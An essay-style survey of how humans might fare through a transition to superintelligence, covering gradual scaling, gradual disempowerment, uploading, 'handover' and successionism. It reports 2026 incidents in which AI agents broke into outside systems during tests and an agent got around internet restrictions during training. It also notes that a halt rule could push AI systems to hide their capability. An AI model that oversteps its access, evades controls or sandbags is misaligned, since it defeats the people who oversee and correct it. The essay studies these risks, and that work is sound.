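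He thinks the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early. His main comparison is with electricity. Factories once had a single large steam engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric generator and kept the rest, which brought little benefit. It took 40 years to work out that electricity could deliver power wherever it was needed, so a factory could be laid out as an assembly line. Owners also had to change how they trained and hired workers, and governments had to write new labour laws.

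If AI follows this pattern, a sudden advance in a laboratory would not cause an equally sudden change in the economy. AI would continue to work through human organisations for a long time, and people would keep the leverage that comes from being needed.

But factory owners had to work out for themselves what electricity was good for. A sufficiently capable AI could help redesign the factory, train its staff and draft the new rules, which might shorten the slowest stage. New companies could also build themselves around AI from the start, so adoption would depend less on old companies changing. And some uses don't need society to reorganise. A single government or company could use a superhuman hacking system the day it was ready.

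Narayanan accepts that his framework would not apply if some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, made AI's future impact very different from that of past technologies. He takes this possibility seriously, though he thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. His framework is therefore a reason to doubt that the transition will be fast, but it is much less reassuring to someone who already believes that an intelligence explosion is coming.

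### Making the steps small

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for releasing increasingly powerful systems gradually, so that people and governments could experience each one, adapt the economy and put regulation in place before the next.

The same document gave a reason for starting early. If chips piled up before anyone built advanced AI, the first developer to succeed could run it on an enormous stock of computers at once, and capability would jump. Many people at OpenAI therefore thought it safest for advanced AI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. This reasoning assumes that chips would pile up even if AI development slowed. A slowdown that also limited chip production would not create the same danger.

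Releasing systems in stages helps most with errors that show up in ordinary use, provided developers have time to fix them before they train the next generation. It would not expose a system that treats people well only because it still depends on them, and the stage at which people can no longer correct such a system might look the same as earlier ones. Wide release also makes mistakes harder to undo, because hospitals, companies and armies come to rely on the system.

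Chalmers proposed a different method, a "cautious intelligence explosion." Developers would give the first advanced systems a strong aversion to creating successors. People could then study these systems at length before deciding whether to go further. If they did, they would give the next generation the same aversion. The method relies on the AI's own motivations to slow progress, so it still requires some success at alignment, but an aversion to one kind of act may be easier to instil than care for everything people value. Chalmers considered the method "very far from foolproof."

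More time would also improve decisions unrelated to alignment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis and believed that the American government would have chosen a different and far riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours. Procedures can be slow even in an emergency. In 2020, American regulators met to consider emergency use of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after its main trial results came out, possibly because the law required 15 days' notice of the meeting. AI advisers could prepare such decisions faster, but the people making them would still need time to understand the advice.

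Slower progress helps keep rivals in check because it makes a lead of a few months less decisive. The paper also recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. This would reduce the danger of a single dominant power, but more parties would have to agree before anyone could slow down.

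### Humans who keep pace

The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects humans to avoid being left behind by merging with machines. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), as Fortune (2026) summarises it, predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045. If everyone merged in time, no weaker group would need a stronger one to make room for it. But Kurzweil's dates leave about 16 years before the merger in which AI could pull ahead.

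Chalmers also prefers integration, one of four outcomes he sees for humans, in which people become superintelligent themselves. He thinks many would dislike isolation because it would cut them off from progress elsewhere. Living alongside AI systems as inferiors might be unworkable because the systems would think enormously faster, and it could make human lives seem much less significant.

Biology makes it hard for humans to keep up with AI. Neurons fire at most several hundred times a second, while the switches in a computer chip can change state billions of times a second. Each generation of human genetic improvement would take about 25 years, while companies now release new AI models every few months.

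Amdahl's law also limits what people could gain by connecting a brain to a computer. If the brain still did a tenth of the work at its natural speed, the combination could never be more than ten times as fast as an unaided brain. Anyone who wanted to go faster would have to hand over more of that tenth to the computer. Chalmers concludes that people who want to match nonbiological systems in the long run will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely.

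They would do this by uploading. In one version, technicians freeze a brain, cut it into thin layers, record how its neurons connect and build a working model in a computer, destroying the original. In another, tiny devices learn to imitate individual neurons and replace them one at a time. A third would scan the brain without harming it, but Chalmers saw no near-term technology that could do this in enough detail.

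Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be conscious. Some think that only biological systems can have experiences. Chalmers thinks that the right organisation is enough, and argues for this by imagining that a person's neurons are gradually replaced with artificial parts that behave in exactly the same way. The person would go on talking and acting as before. If consciousness disappeared, it would have to vanish when one tiny part changed or fade away without the person noticing. Chalmers finds both hard to believe, so he concludes that consciousness would remain. The argument assumes that artificial parts could copy everything relevant about neurons, and that people could not be so badly wrong about their own experience.

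A conscious upload might still be somebody else. Chalmers gives an argument for each side:

- Suppose a computer runs a copy of Dave's mind while his brain remains unharmed. It seems natural to say that Dave is the man with the brain and that the computer holds a copy. If the copy isn't Dave while his brain exists, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn it into him.
- Suppose instead that doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain every month for 100 months. No single replacement seems enough to kill him, so he should still be there at the end. If he survives a change that takes years, it is unclear why a faster one would kill him.

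Chalmers leans towards thinking people would survive uploading, but says he would hesitate to undergo a version that destroyed his brain. Other philosophers are divided. In a 2009 survey, 931 of them considered a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. About 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% that the person dies.

If the pessimists are right, a world of uploads might preserve human memories and values without preserving any of the people who had them. Altman expects many people to go on living much as they do now while others "plug in", so most of humanity could end up as the weaker party even if the optimists are right. Chalmers thinks research on nonhuman AI may well succeed before anyone can emulate a brain, in which case humans could catch up only if the AI helped them or at least let them.

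### Losing influence without a takeover

Slow change could also bring about the outcome it is supposed to prevent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because they need human work and thought to keep running. If AI gradually replaces that work, these systems lose a reason to serve people. This can happen without any AI seizing power or even disobeying its user.

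People are now both the economy's main workers and its main customers. Wages make up around 60% of American GDP and consumer spending around 70%. People earn money because their work is useful, and their spending guides what companies produce. AI workers don't tire, cost little to copy, and aren't subject to a minimum wage or payroll tax, so a company that keeps its human staff risks losing to one that replaces them. As people expect more automation, they also invest less in training for jobs that may disappear, which makes AI even more attractive to employers.

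As wages shrink as a share of the economy, ordinary people account for less of the demand, and companies increasingly produce for other buyers. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment if people remain well off. For example, if the economy grew tenfold while people's share of spending fell from 70% to 10%, they could buy about 43% more than before, but their spending would direct only a tenth of the economy. Absolute disempowerment follows if AI systems also outbid people for land and energy, or if supply chains that people need become too unprofitable to maintain. People would then struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looked wealthy.

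In the cultural part of the argument, ideas and customs spread from person to person. Because they have always needed people to carry them, the most destructive ones have tended to disappear along with the communities that adopted them. AI removes this limit if it can create and spread culture by itself. It could also produce addictive entertainment or extreme ideologies faster than people learned to resist them.

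Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and later models trained on text that included those posts and articles. A few lines of prompting could then get other companies' models to behave similarly.

People may also become more attached to machines. Kulveit and colleagues report that a growing number of users already describe AI models as close friends, and companies are developing AI romantic partners. These AIs are always patient and never in a bad mood, so they might compete with people even for affection. That could weaken what Altman thinks is a lasting human advantage, that people care about other people and not very much about machines.

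States have depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would, like an oil state, have less need to listen to its citizens. If AI also ran its police and army, there would be no human soldiers or police to refuse an order, and the government might stop a protest before it began. Elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to draft laws and even to explain existing ones. Rivalry between countries would push governments in this direction, because a state that kept humans in every role might fall behind one that didn't.

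Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one of these systems to correct another can simply move the problem. If AI takes most jobs and the state pays everyone an income, people are protected from the market but depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Companies that profit from automation can also spend their gains on lobbying and advertising, which weakens resistance in politics and culture. The paper concludes that humanity's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and might even end in extinction. It suggests measuring human influence and limiting AI's, but says that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this loss.

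### Why people might not slide into it

The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that such scenarios are about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It argues that handing decisions to AI isn't necessarily bad, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. An aligned AI might carry out their wishes better than they could, and refusing its help might be a grave mistake. The post also suggests that people could deal with the problems as they appeared.

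This is a good reply to the assumption that delegating a decision always means losing control of it. A patient who lets a surgeon operate may get more of what she wants than one who insists on operating on herself. But the patient can choose another surgeon, and "aligned AI" has to be aligned with somebody. The president may become a dictator if a government's AI serves him or her, but an AI that serves the state as an institution might preserve the state while no citizen has any real say.

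Companies work for their shareholders, so it isn't obvious how humans as a group would lose their purchasing power in this scenario while they owned the companies that used AI. The shareholders' own AI advisers could warn them if managers began to neglect their interests. Everyone would lose out only if something broke the owners' control. It is easier to see how people who own almost nothing would lose out, which supports the view that concentrated power is the more likely danger.

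Good advice might not be enough if competition is the problem. An honest adviser could tell a company to automate because its rivals will, and tell each rival the same. Smarter advisers might help everyone agree to stop the race, or they might find cleverer ways to get ahead in it. It is uncertain which effect would be stronger, and the case for gradual disempowerment under well-aligned AI depends heavily on the answer.

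Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that gradual scenarios are full of feedback that makes matters worse and contain none that holds them back. Society is passive in these scenarios, although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and Hollywood writers demanded protection from AI when they went on strike in 2023. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

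He also doubts that AI would spread the same way everywhere. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI. He imagines political conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and a resistance of people who have lost work or autonomy. The expectation of superintelligence could cause upheaval before the technology arrived, an event he calls a social singularity.

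Resistance makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a better result. Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Protest has the best chance while employers and states still need the protesters, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to fade. Differences between countries help only if those that keep people in charge can compete with those that don't. Jedlička's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that nobody will notice or fight back than against the claim that people will lose if they start too late.

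### Whether slowness changes the destination

Whether a slower transition turns out better depends on what people do with the extra time. If ten steps separate today's AI from superintelligence, each might carry a 7% risk of an irreversible disaster. Unless people use the extra time to lower that risk, the chance of getting through all ten steps is about 48%, whether each takes a month or a year.

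If a year of work on each step cuts its risk to 2%, the chance of success rises to about 82%. But waiting can also be dangerous, because it leaves time for a war or a reckless rival. Suppose these add a 6% risk of disaster each year. The slow route takes ten years, so its chance of success falls to about 44%. The fast route takes ten months, and its chance of success is about 46%. A delay is worthwhile only if the work done during it reduces the risk by more than the delay adds.

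Not all the work done during gradual scaling would last. A reliable way to align AI would keep protecting people after they lost their leverage, but a law that depends on citizens' ability to strike or vote out a government would not, unless something else came to enforce it. Time for people to get used to AI could even make things worse if they got used to leaving every important decision to machines.

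People also have to be able to stop or turn back when they discover a problem. For this reason, Mohseni recommends monitoring both how capable AI systems are and how much they still depend on human labour, chips and power. A rule to halt any system that appears highly capable would give systems a reason to seem less capable than they are.

Gradual scaling would change the outcome most directly if people kept AI below the level at which it no longer needed them. They would then have to maintain that limit indefinitely, even though each improvement in chips and algorithms would make it easier for somebody to break. More realistically, people would delay further scaling only until they had finished particular work, such as developing a method for checking an AI's goals.

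### Attempts to slow down in 2026

Whether to slow AI development deliberately became a practical question in 2026. In July, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for a slowdown. That month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI then suspended some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

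In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too. Later that month, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and halted any use of them with tools, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026).

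These pauses are examples of the restraining feedback that Jedlička finds missing from gradual scenarios. The feedback is limited, since the pauses followed visible incidents and each company decided for itself when to stop and resume. Competition makes longer pauses harder. In February, Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

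The Associated Press (2026) reported at the end of September, in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, that the American government opposed a general slowdown. The president and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors that day, but it had no legal force.

Chalmers had heard the reasoning behind such opposition years earlier, when he discussed with people at the West Point military academy whether the United States would try to prevent an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power might then cause one first. An agreement between the leading countries could remove that reason if each could check that the others were complying. In late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and to further talks, but by early October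 they had announced no joint limit on the pace of development.

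## What kind of place humans could have

If humans survive the transition, whether through alignment, slow progress or luck, their lives could still take very different forms. Chalmers gives four options (extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration) and ranks them by what would be good for humans, which may differ from what would be best overall.

Chalmers prefers integration to isolation or inferiority. He thinks isolation, in which humans, the machines or both might live in a simulated world, would cut people off from progress. He thinks inferiority, which means living alongside far more capable systems, would make people's lives less significant. Inferiority would be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still much prefer to be their peer.

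The objection to isolation is partly a matter of taste. The Amish restrict their use of modern technology and seem content to let others pursue progress, although any of them can leave. People still play and watch chess decades after programs began beating the best players, which weakens the worry about significance. But chess players still run their own clubs and tournaments. Chalmers sorts the options by ability and contact, which leaves out who makes the decisions. A government minister may know far less than the scientists who advise her and still have authority over them.

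### Four arrangements

For any arrangement, it matters who could end it and whether people would be worse off than before AI existed.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a hopeful outcome in which humans live in something like a protected reserve. They would get a sliver of the available resources and live as well as anyone could on it. The essay points out that farm animals suffer because people profit from practices that hurt them. A superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would have no such reason to mistreat them. But people in the reserve could never become as capable as the strongest AI systems, because they would lack the matter and energy to do so.

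The AI systems could end this arrangement at any time. A commenter on the essay calls the balance very fragile, because humans would die out if the systems valued them slightly less, and the systems would share power with humans if they valued them slightly more. Stronger parties have ended such arrangements before. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877.

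A reserve might also preserve humanity without accommodating anyone alive today. A reply in the same discussion raises the possibility that a stingy superintelligence would keep genetic data and internet archives, then rebuild humanity later, when it is more convenient.

Wards of a benevolent ruler would get more attention than people in a reserve. The AI would run the government and the economy for their good, and they might be far healthier and richer than people are now. Only the ruler, or something that replaced it, could end this arrangement. The ruler would want its wards to do well, which makes them safer in one respect than people in a reserve but also gives the ruler more reason to interfere in their lives.

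Hanson's retirees, who live on what they own, would have more say over their own lives because they could decide what to buy and where to live without asking anyone. But the arrangement wouldn't help people who own nothing, and whoever enforces property law could end it. Mohseni notes that the average human can be above the pre-AI baseline while most people are below it. Suppose everyone starts with an income of 1. If the incomes of the tenth who own shares in AI rise to 20 and everyone else's fall to 0.5, the average rises to 2.45 even though nine people in ten are poorer.

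Citizens who can still overrule AIs could end or change the arrangement themselves, but a legal right to overrule them isn't enough. British monarchs still have the legal right to refuse to approve an act of Parliament, but none has used it since 1708. Voters' power could become similarly ceremonial if every official and soldier were an AI. It would be real only if the AIs carried out even the decisions they evaluated as mistaken, and if people could check that they had.

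| Arrangement | Chalmers's option | Who could end it | Compared with before AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protected reserve | Isolation | The AI systems outside | Possibly better, with little room to grow |
| Wards of a benevolent ruler | Inferiority | The ruler or its successor | Richer, with no political power |
| Owners living on investments | Inferiority | Whoever enforces property law | Richer for those who own enough |
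| Citizens who can overrule the machines | Inferiority in ability only | The citizens, while the machines obey | Probably richer, with political power |

The first three could all count as accommodation if people had enough freedom in their daily lives, but none is secure without the goodwill of whoever is in charge. The pre-AI baseline may also be too low a standard. Mohseni doesn't claim it is the right one, and says some outcomes would fare differently under a standard of fair division. People might live better than anyone does today and still receive a tiny part of what their inventions produce.

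Integration would protect only the people who integrated, and perhaps not all of them. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) asks who will own the computers that digital minds run on, and whether poor people would get a place on them as well as billionaires. An upload on somebody else's computer is in much the same position as a ward. The article also argues that uploads would differ enough from biological humans to form a new species. If so, and if everyone uploaded, Chalmers's preferred option would also make the human species extinct, though perhaps without anyone dying.

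### Comfort without control

In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large company. He expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule over everyone permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than the one he feared most, in which everyone dies. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and had already found such views common there. People use the word "handover" for the idea that humanity gives up control of its future to AI and lives on in comfort.

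Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who writes that if people built a godlike AI and were convinced it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. She asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough for this. She also finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under such a ruler, at what point most of humanity would have consented to it, or how people would remain useful to one another once machines did all the work.

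These objections need different answers. A worldwide vote could supply consent, at least from the majority, but it would bind voters' grandchildren to a decision nobody could reverse, and it would not make people useful. Some people in the industry share Teslo's unease. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* (2026). He wants a future that gives all humans more agency.

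People want power over their rulers partly as insurance. A ruler may change, or may have misunderstood what people need, and an election lets people replace the ruler without first proving the ruler wrong. Control may matter even if the ruler never makes a mistake. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that the slave of a kindly master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and chooses not to. A benevolent AI that knew how much people valued self-government might leave many decisions to them. But they would hold that power by the AI's permission, as Hume's imaginary creatures held their possessions by permission of humans.

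Mohseni includes this interest in his model by giving control a weight c in the human payoff, between 0 and 1:

(1 − c) × v + c × k

Here v is the value of what people consume, and k is their share of control, which was 1 before AI. Suppose v was 0.632 before AI, as in his main model, and can approach 1 but never exceed it, however rich people become.

| Weight on control c | Payoff before AI | Highest payoff with no control |
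| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

People who give control a weight of 0.2 could be better off as very rich wards, but for those who give it a weight of 0.4, no amount of wealth would make up for losing control entirely.

Mohseni's result about correction concerns people who want to keep control. Even an AI that has no use for more resources will let them keep it only if it cares about them to some extent, because they might use that control to change what the AI is doing. But he agrees with Barnett that people who want only consumption take few resources to satisfy, and that an AI with a limited goal has little reason to harm them.

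Defenders of handover can reply that many people would accept the trade. A reader commenting in Forethought's newsletter points out that the vast majority of people already have no real political power. The reader distinguishes agency over one's own life from human control of society's biggest decisions. A ward might choose her own home, friends and pastimes but have no influence over civilisation's direction. For someone living in poverty under a dictator, this would be an improvement in almost every respect.

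This is a good argument that life without control could be better than many lives are now, but a less persuasive one that control doesn't matter. A single voter has almost no influence, but voters together can remove a government, and even dictators have to worry about revolt. After a complete handover, people could do nothing about a ruler that had gone wrong, even if they all acted together.

Keeping humans in charge also has dangers. An essay published by Forethought warns that AI could lock in the moral beliefs of 21st-century people, some of which may be badly mistaken. It argues that if people do hand over control, they should hand it to AI systems that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, even when those conclusions depart from current practice. Such systems might correct errors that no electorate would notice. They might also conclude that humans should give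 up their place, and humans would by then be unable to refuse.

### Whether humans should be succeeded

Some people doubt that posthuman entities would owe humans a place. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI through rewards), has asked whether it would really be so bad if AI systems took over and killed everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him as saying that many predecessors gave way to humans, and that it is arrogant to think the human form should live forever.

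Sutton discussed succession again in 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*. According to a summary, *The Bitter Lesson and the Era of Experience*, he argues that humanity has no unified way to stop AI development and that researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works. He thinks they will then probably build superintelligence, and that the most intelligent systems will naturally gain power and resources. In his view, humanity's successors could be AI systems or humans augmented with AI. He sees the change as part of a major transition in the universe, from living things that reproduce to designed intelligence.

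As a prediction, this resembles the argument's first two premises, but it doesn't show that the result would be good. Sutton's remark about arrogance is about value, but it combines two separate claims. Someone can believe that humans will not be the last intelligent beings and still object to killing them. Similarly, parents expect their children to outlive and succeed them, but this doesn't give the children permission to kill them for their property.

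Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues that people should deliberately build a "worthy successor." TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him defining this as an entity with more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and therefore moral value "than all of humanity." In September 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in New York. Sigal Samuel attended and reported on it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

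Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, with kinds of happiness and moral value that humans can't imagine, people should let it. Samuel writes that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were present. She calls people who share Faggella's view successionists. They think it would be wrong to hold such machines back or even to align them with human values. She traces the idea's growing influence partly to effective accelerationism, a movement whose founder has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate."

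#### Musk's bootloader

In August 2014 Elon Musk tweeted that he hoped humans were not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. Ginevra Davis opens *The Silicon Man* (Arena Magazine, 2026) with that tweet and suggests that creating successors might fulfil humanity's purpose. On 5 October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader."

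Émile Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) collects reactions to Musk's post. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI thought Musk was claiming that people were building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) treats the post as a new version of his old warning and notes that he is still concerned about AI safety.

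The post doesn't mention what happens to people afterwards, and Musk's other statements are mixed. After a podcast interview in February, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk did not seem very concerned about human survival so long as the AI systems were conscious and intelligent. In July, Musk said that humans might lose meaningful control within ten years but also predicted a "universal high income", according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us*. In December, the Romanian outlet Gândul (2026) reported him saying he wanted humanity and AI to develop together, in *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu*. Musk has spoken more clearly in public about humans losing control than about whether he would mind if humanity disappeared.

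#### The premises about value

The case for welcoming human extinction needs roughly four premises:

1. Conscious experience is as valuable in a machine as in a human.
2. AI systems could have far more of it, or far better kinds of it, than humans ever will.
3. Benefits to new minds can justify the deaths of people who already exist.
4. The AI systems that people actually build would be minds of this valuable kind.

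Many critics accept the first two. The third is much harder to accept and is needed less often than successionists suggest. Leaving the Earth its sunlight would take less than a billionth of the Sun's output, as Yudkowsky calculated, so someone who only wants consciousness to spread through the universe could leave humans where they are and lose almost nothing.

Only a strict maximiser would insist on replacing humans. If a digital mind ran on 100 watts, as a human body does, the sunlight that reaches the Earth could support about 200,000 digital minds for every person now alive. On a view that adds up happiness and ignores who has it, the happiness of those minds would easily outweigh that of existing people. Most people would take this as a reason to doubt the view. But a reader replying to *Alignment and Succession* argues that any real answer to what makes things valuable leaves open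 the possibility that replacing humans would be best. The reader thinks many forms of successionism are obviously bad, but that nobody can yet rule out all of them.

That is a reasonable position in philosophy, but a poor guide to action that is irreversible and would kill people who have not agreed to it.

#### Two lines of criticism

Torres objects that almost none of the approximately 8.3 billion people on Earth want superintelligence to replace humans or rule them. Some supporters of a posthuman future expect people to change their minds once they understand what it offers. Torres thinks this is very doubtful, because most people don't want to become software or colonise galaxies, however good the offer.

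Faggella seems to agree that successionism is unpopular. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella replied that they were probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. An unpopular view about value can still be correct, but popularity matters more when a small group proposes to make a permanent decision for everyone else. Successionists would need a much better justification than confidence in their own philosophy.

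Torres also complains that people who want AI to run the world have not thought enough about how the transition would happen. The essay's title raises the possibility of war, though Torres does not advocate it. The worry fits the theory of commitment problems, in which people who expect to lose all their power and do not trust the new rulers have a reason to fight while they still can. A plan for peaceful succession therefore has to win over the people it would displace.

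Yudkowsky and Soares start much closer to the successionists. They care about minds regardless of what those minds are made of, hope that humanity will one day build minds that surpass it, and would regard a future locked into today's values as dystopian. They consider killing everyone a terrible wrong in itself, but they disagree mainly with the fourth premise, because a superintelligence might not be conscious, and even if it were, it might not want to create other conscious minds, let alone happy ones.

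Their story about titanium cubes ends with an AI that has killed humanity and several alien civilisations. It fills galaxies with puppet shows, each slightly different, to satisfy drives left over from its training. The AI has no feelings, and nobody is watching. The shows are complex and took enormous intelligence to produce, but on Faggella's own account they would be worthless, because the flame has gone out.

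Yudkowsky and Soares add that valuing many kinds of minds is a reason to be careful about which mind gets absolute power, because a single intolerant mind could prevent any others from existing. Faggella already concedes, by using the word "worthy", that some successors would be unacceptable. Somebody would then have to make sure that the successor was conscious and that it valued consciousness in others. This is value alignment with a different target, and it may be harder than the usual kind because there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines.

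*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers an explanation of why the idea that AI is humanity's rightful heir appeals to people who build AI. They believe that their work may be extremely dangerous, but they also want to think of themselves as doing good, and the idea removes this conflict. This may well explain how the idea spreads, but it doesn't refute it.

Yudkowsky and Soares want people to stop building superintelligence for the foreseeable future and find a saner approach. A successionist who cared about getting the right successor would have good reason to agree, since even a century's delay would be very short compared with the billions of years the successor might last.
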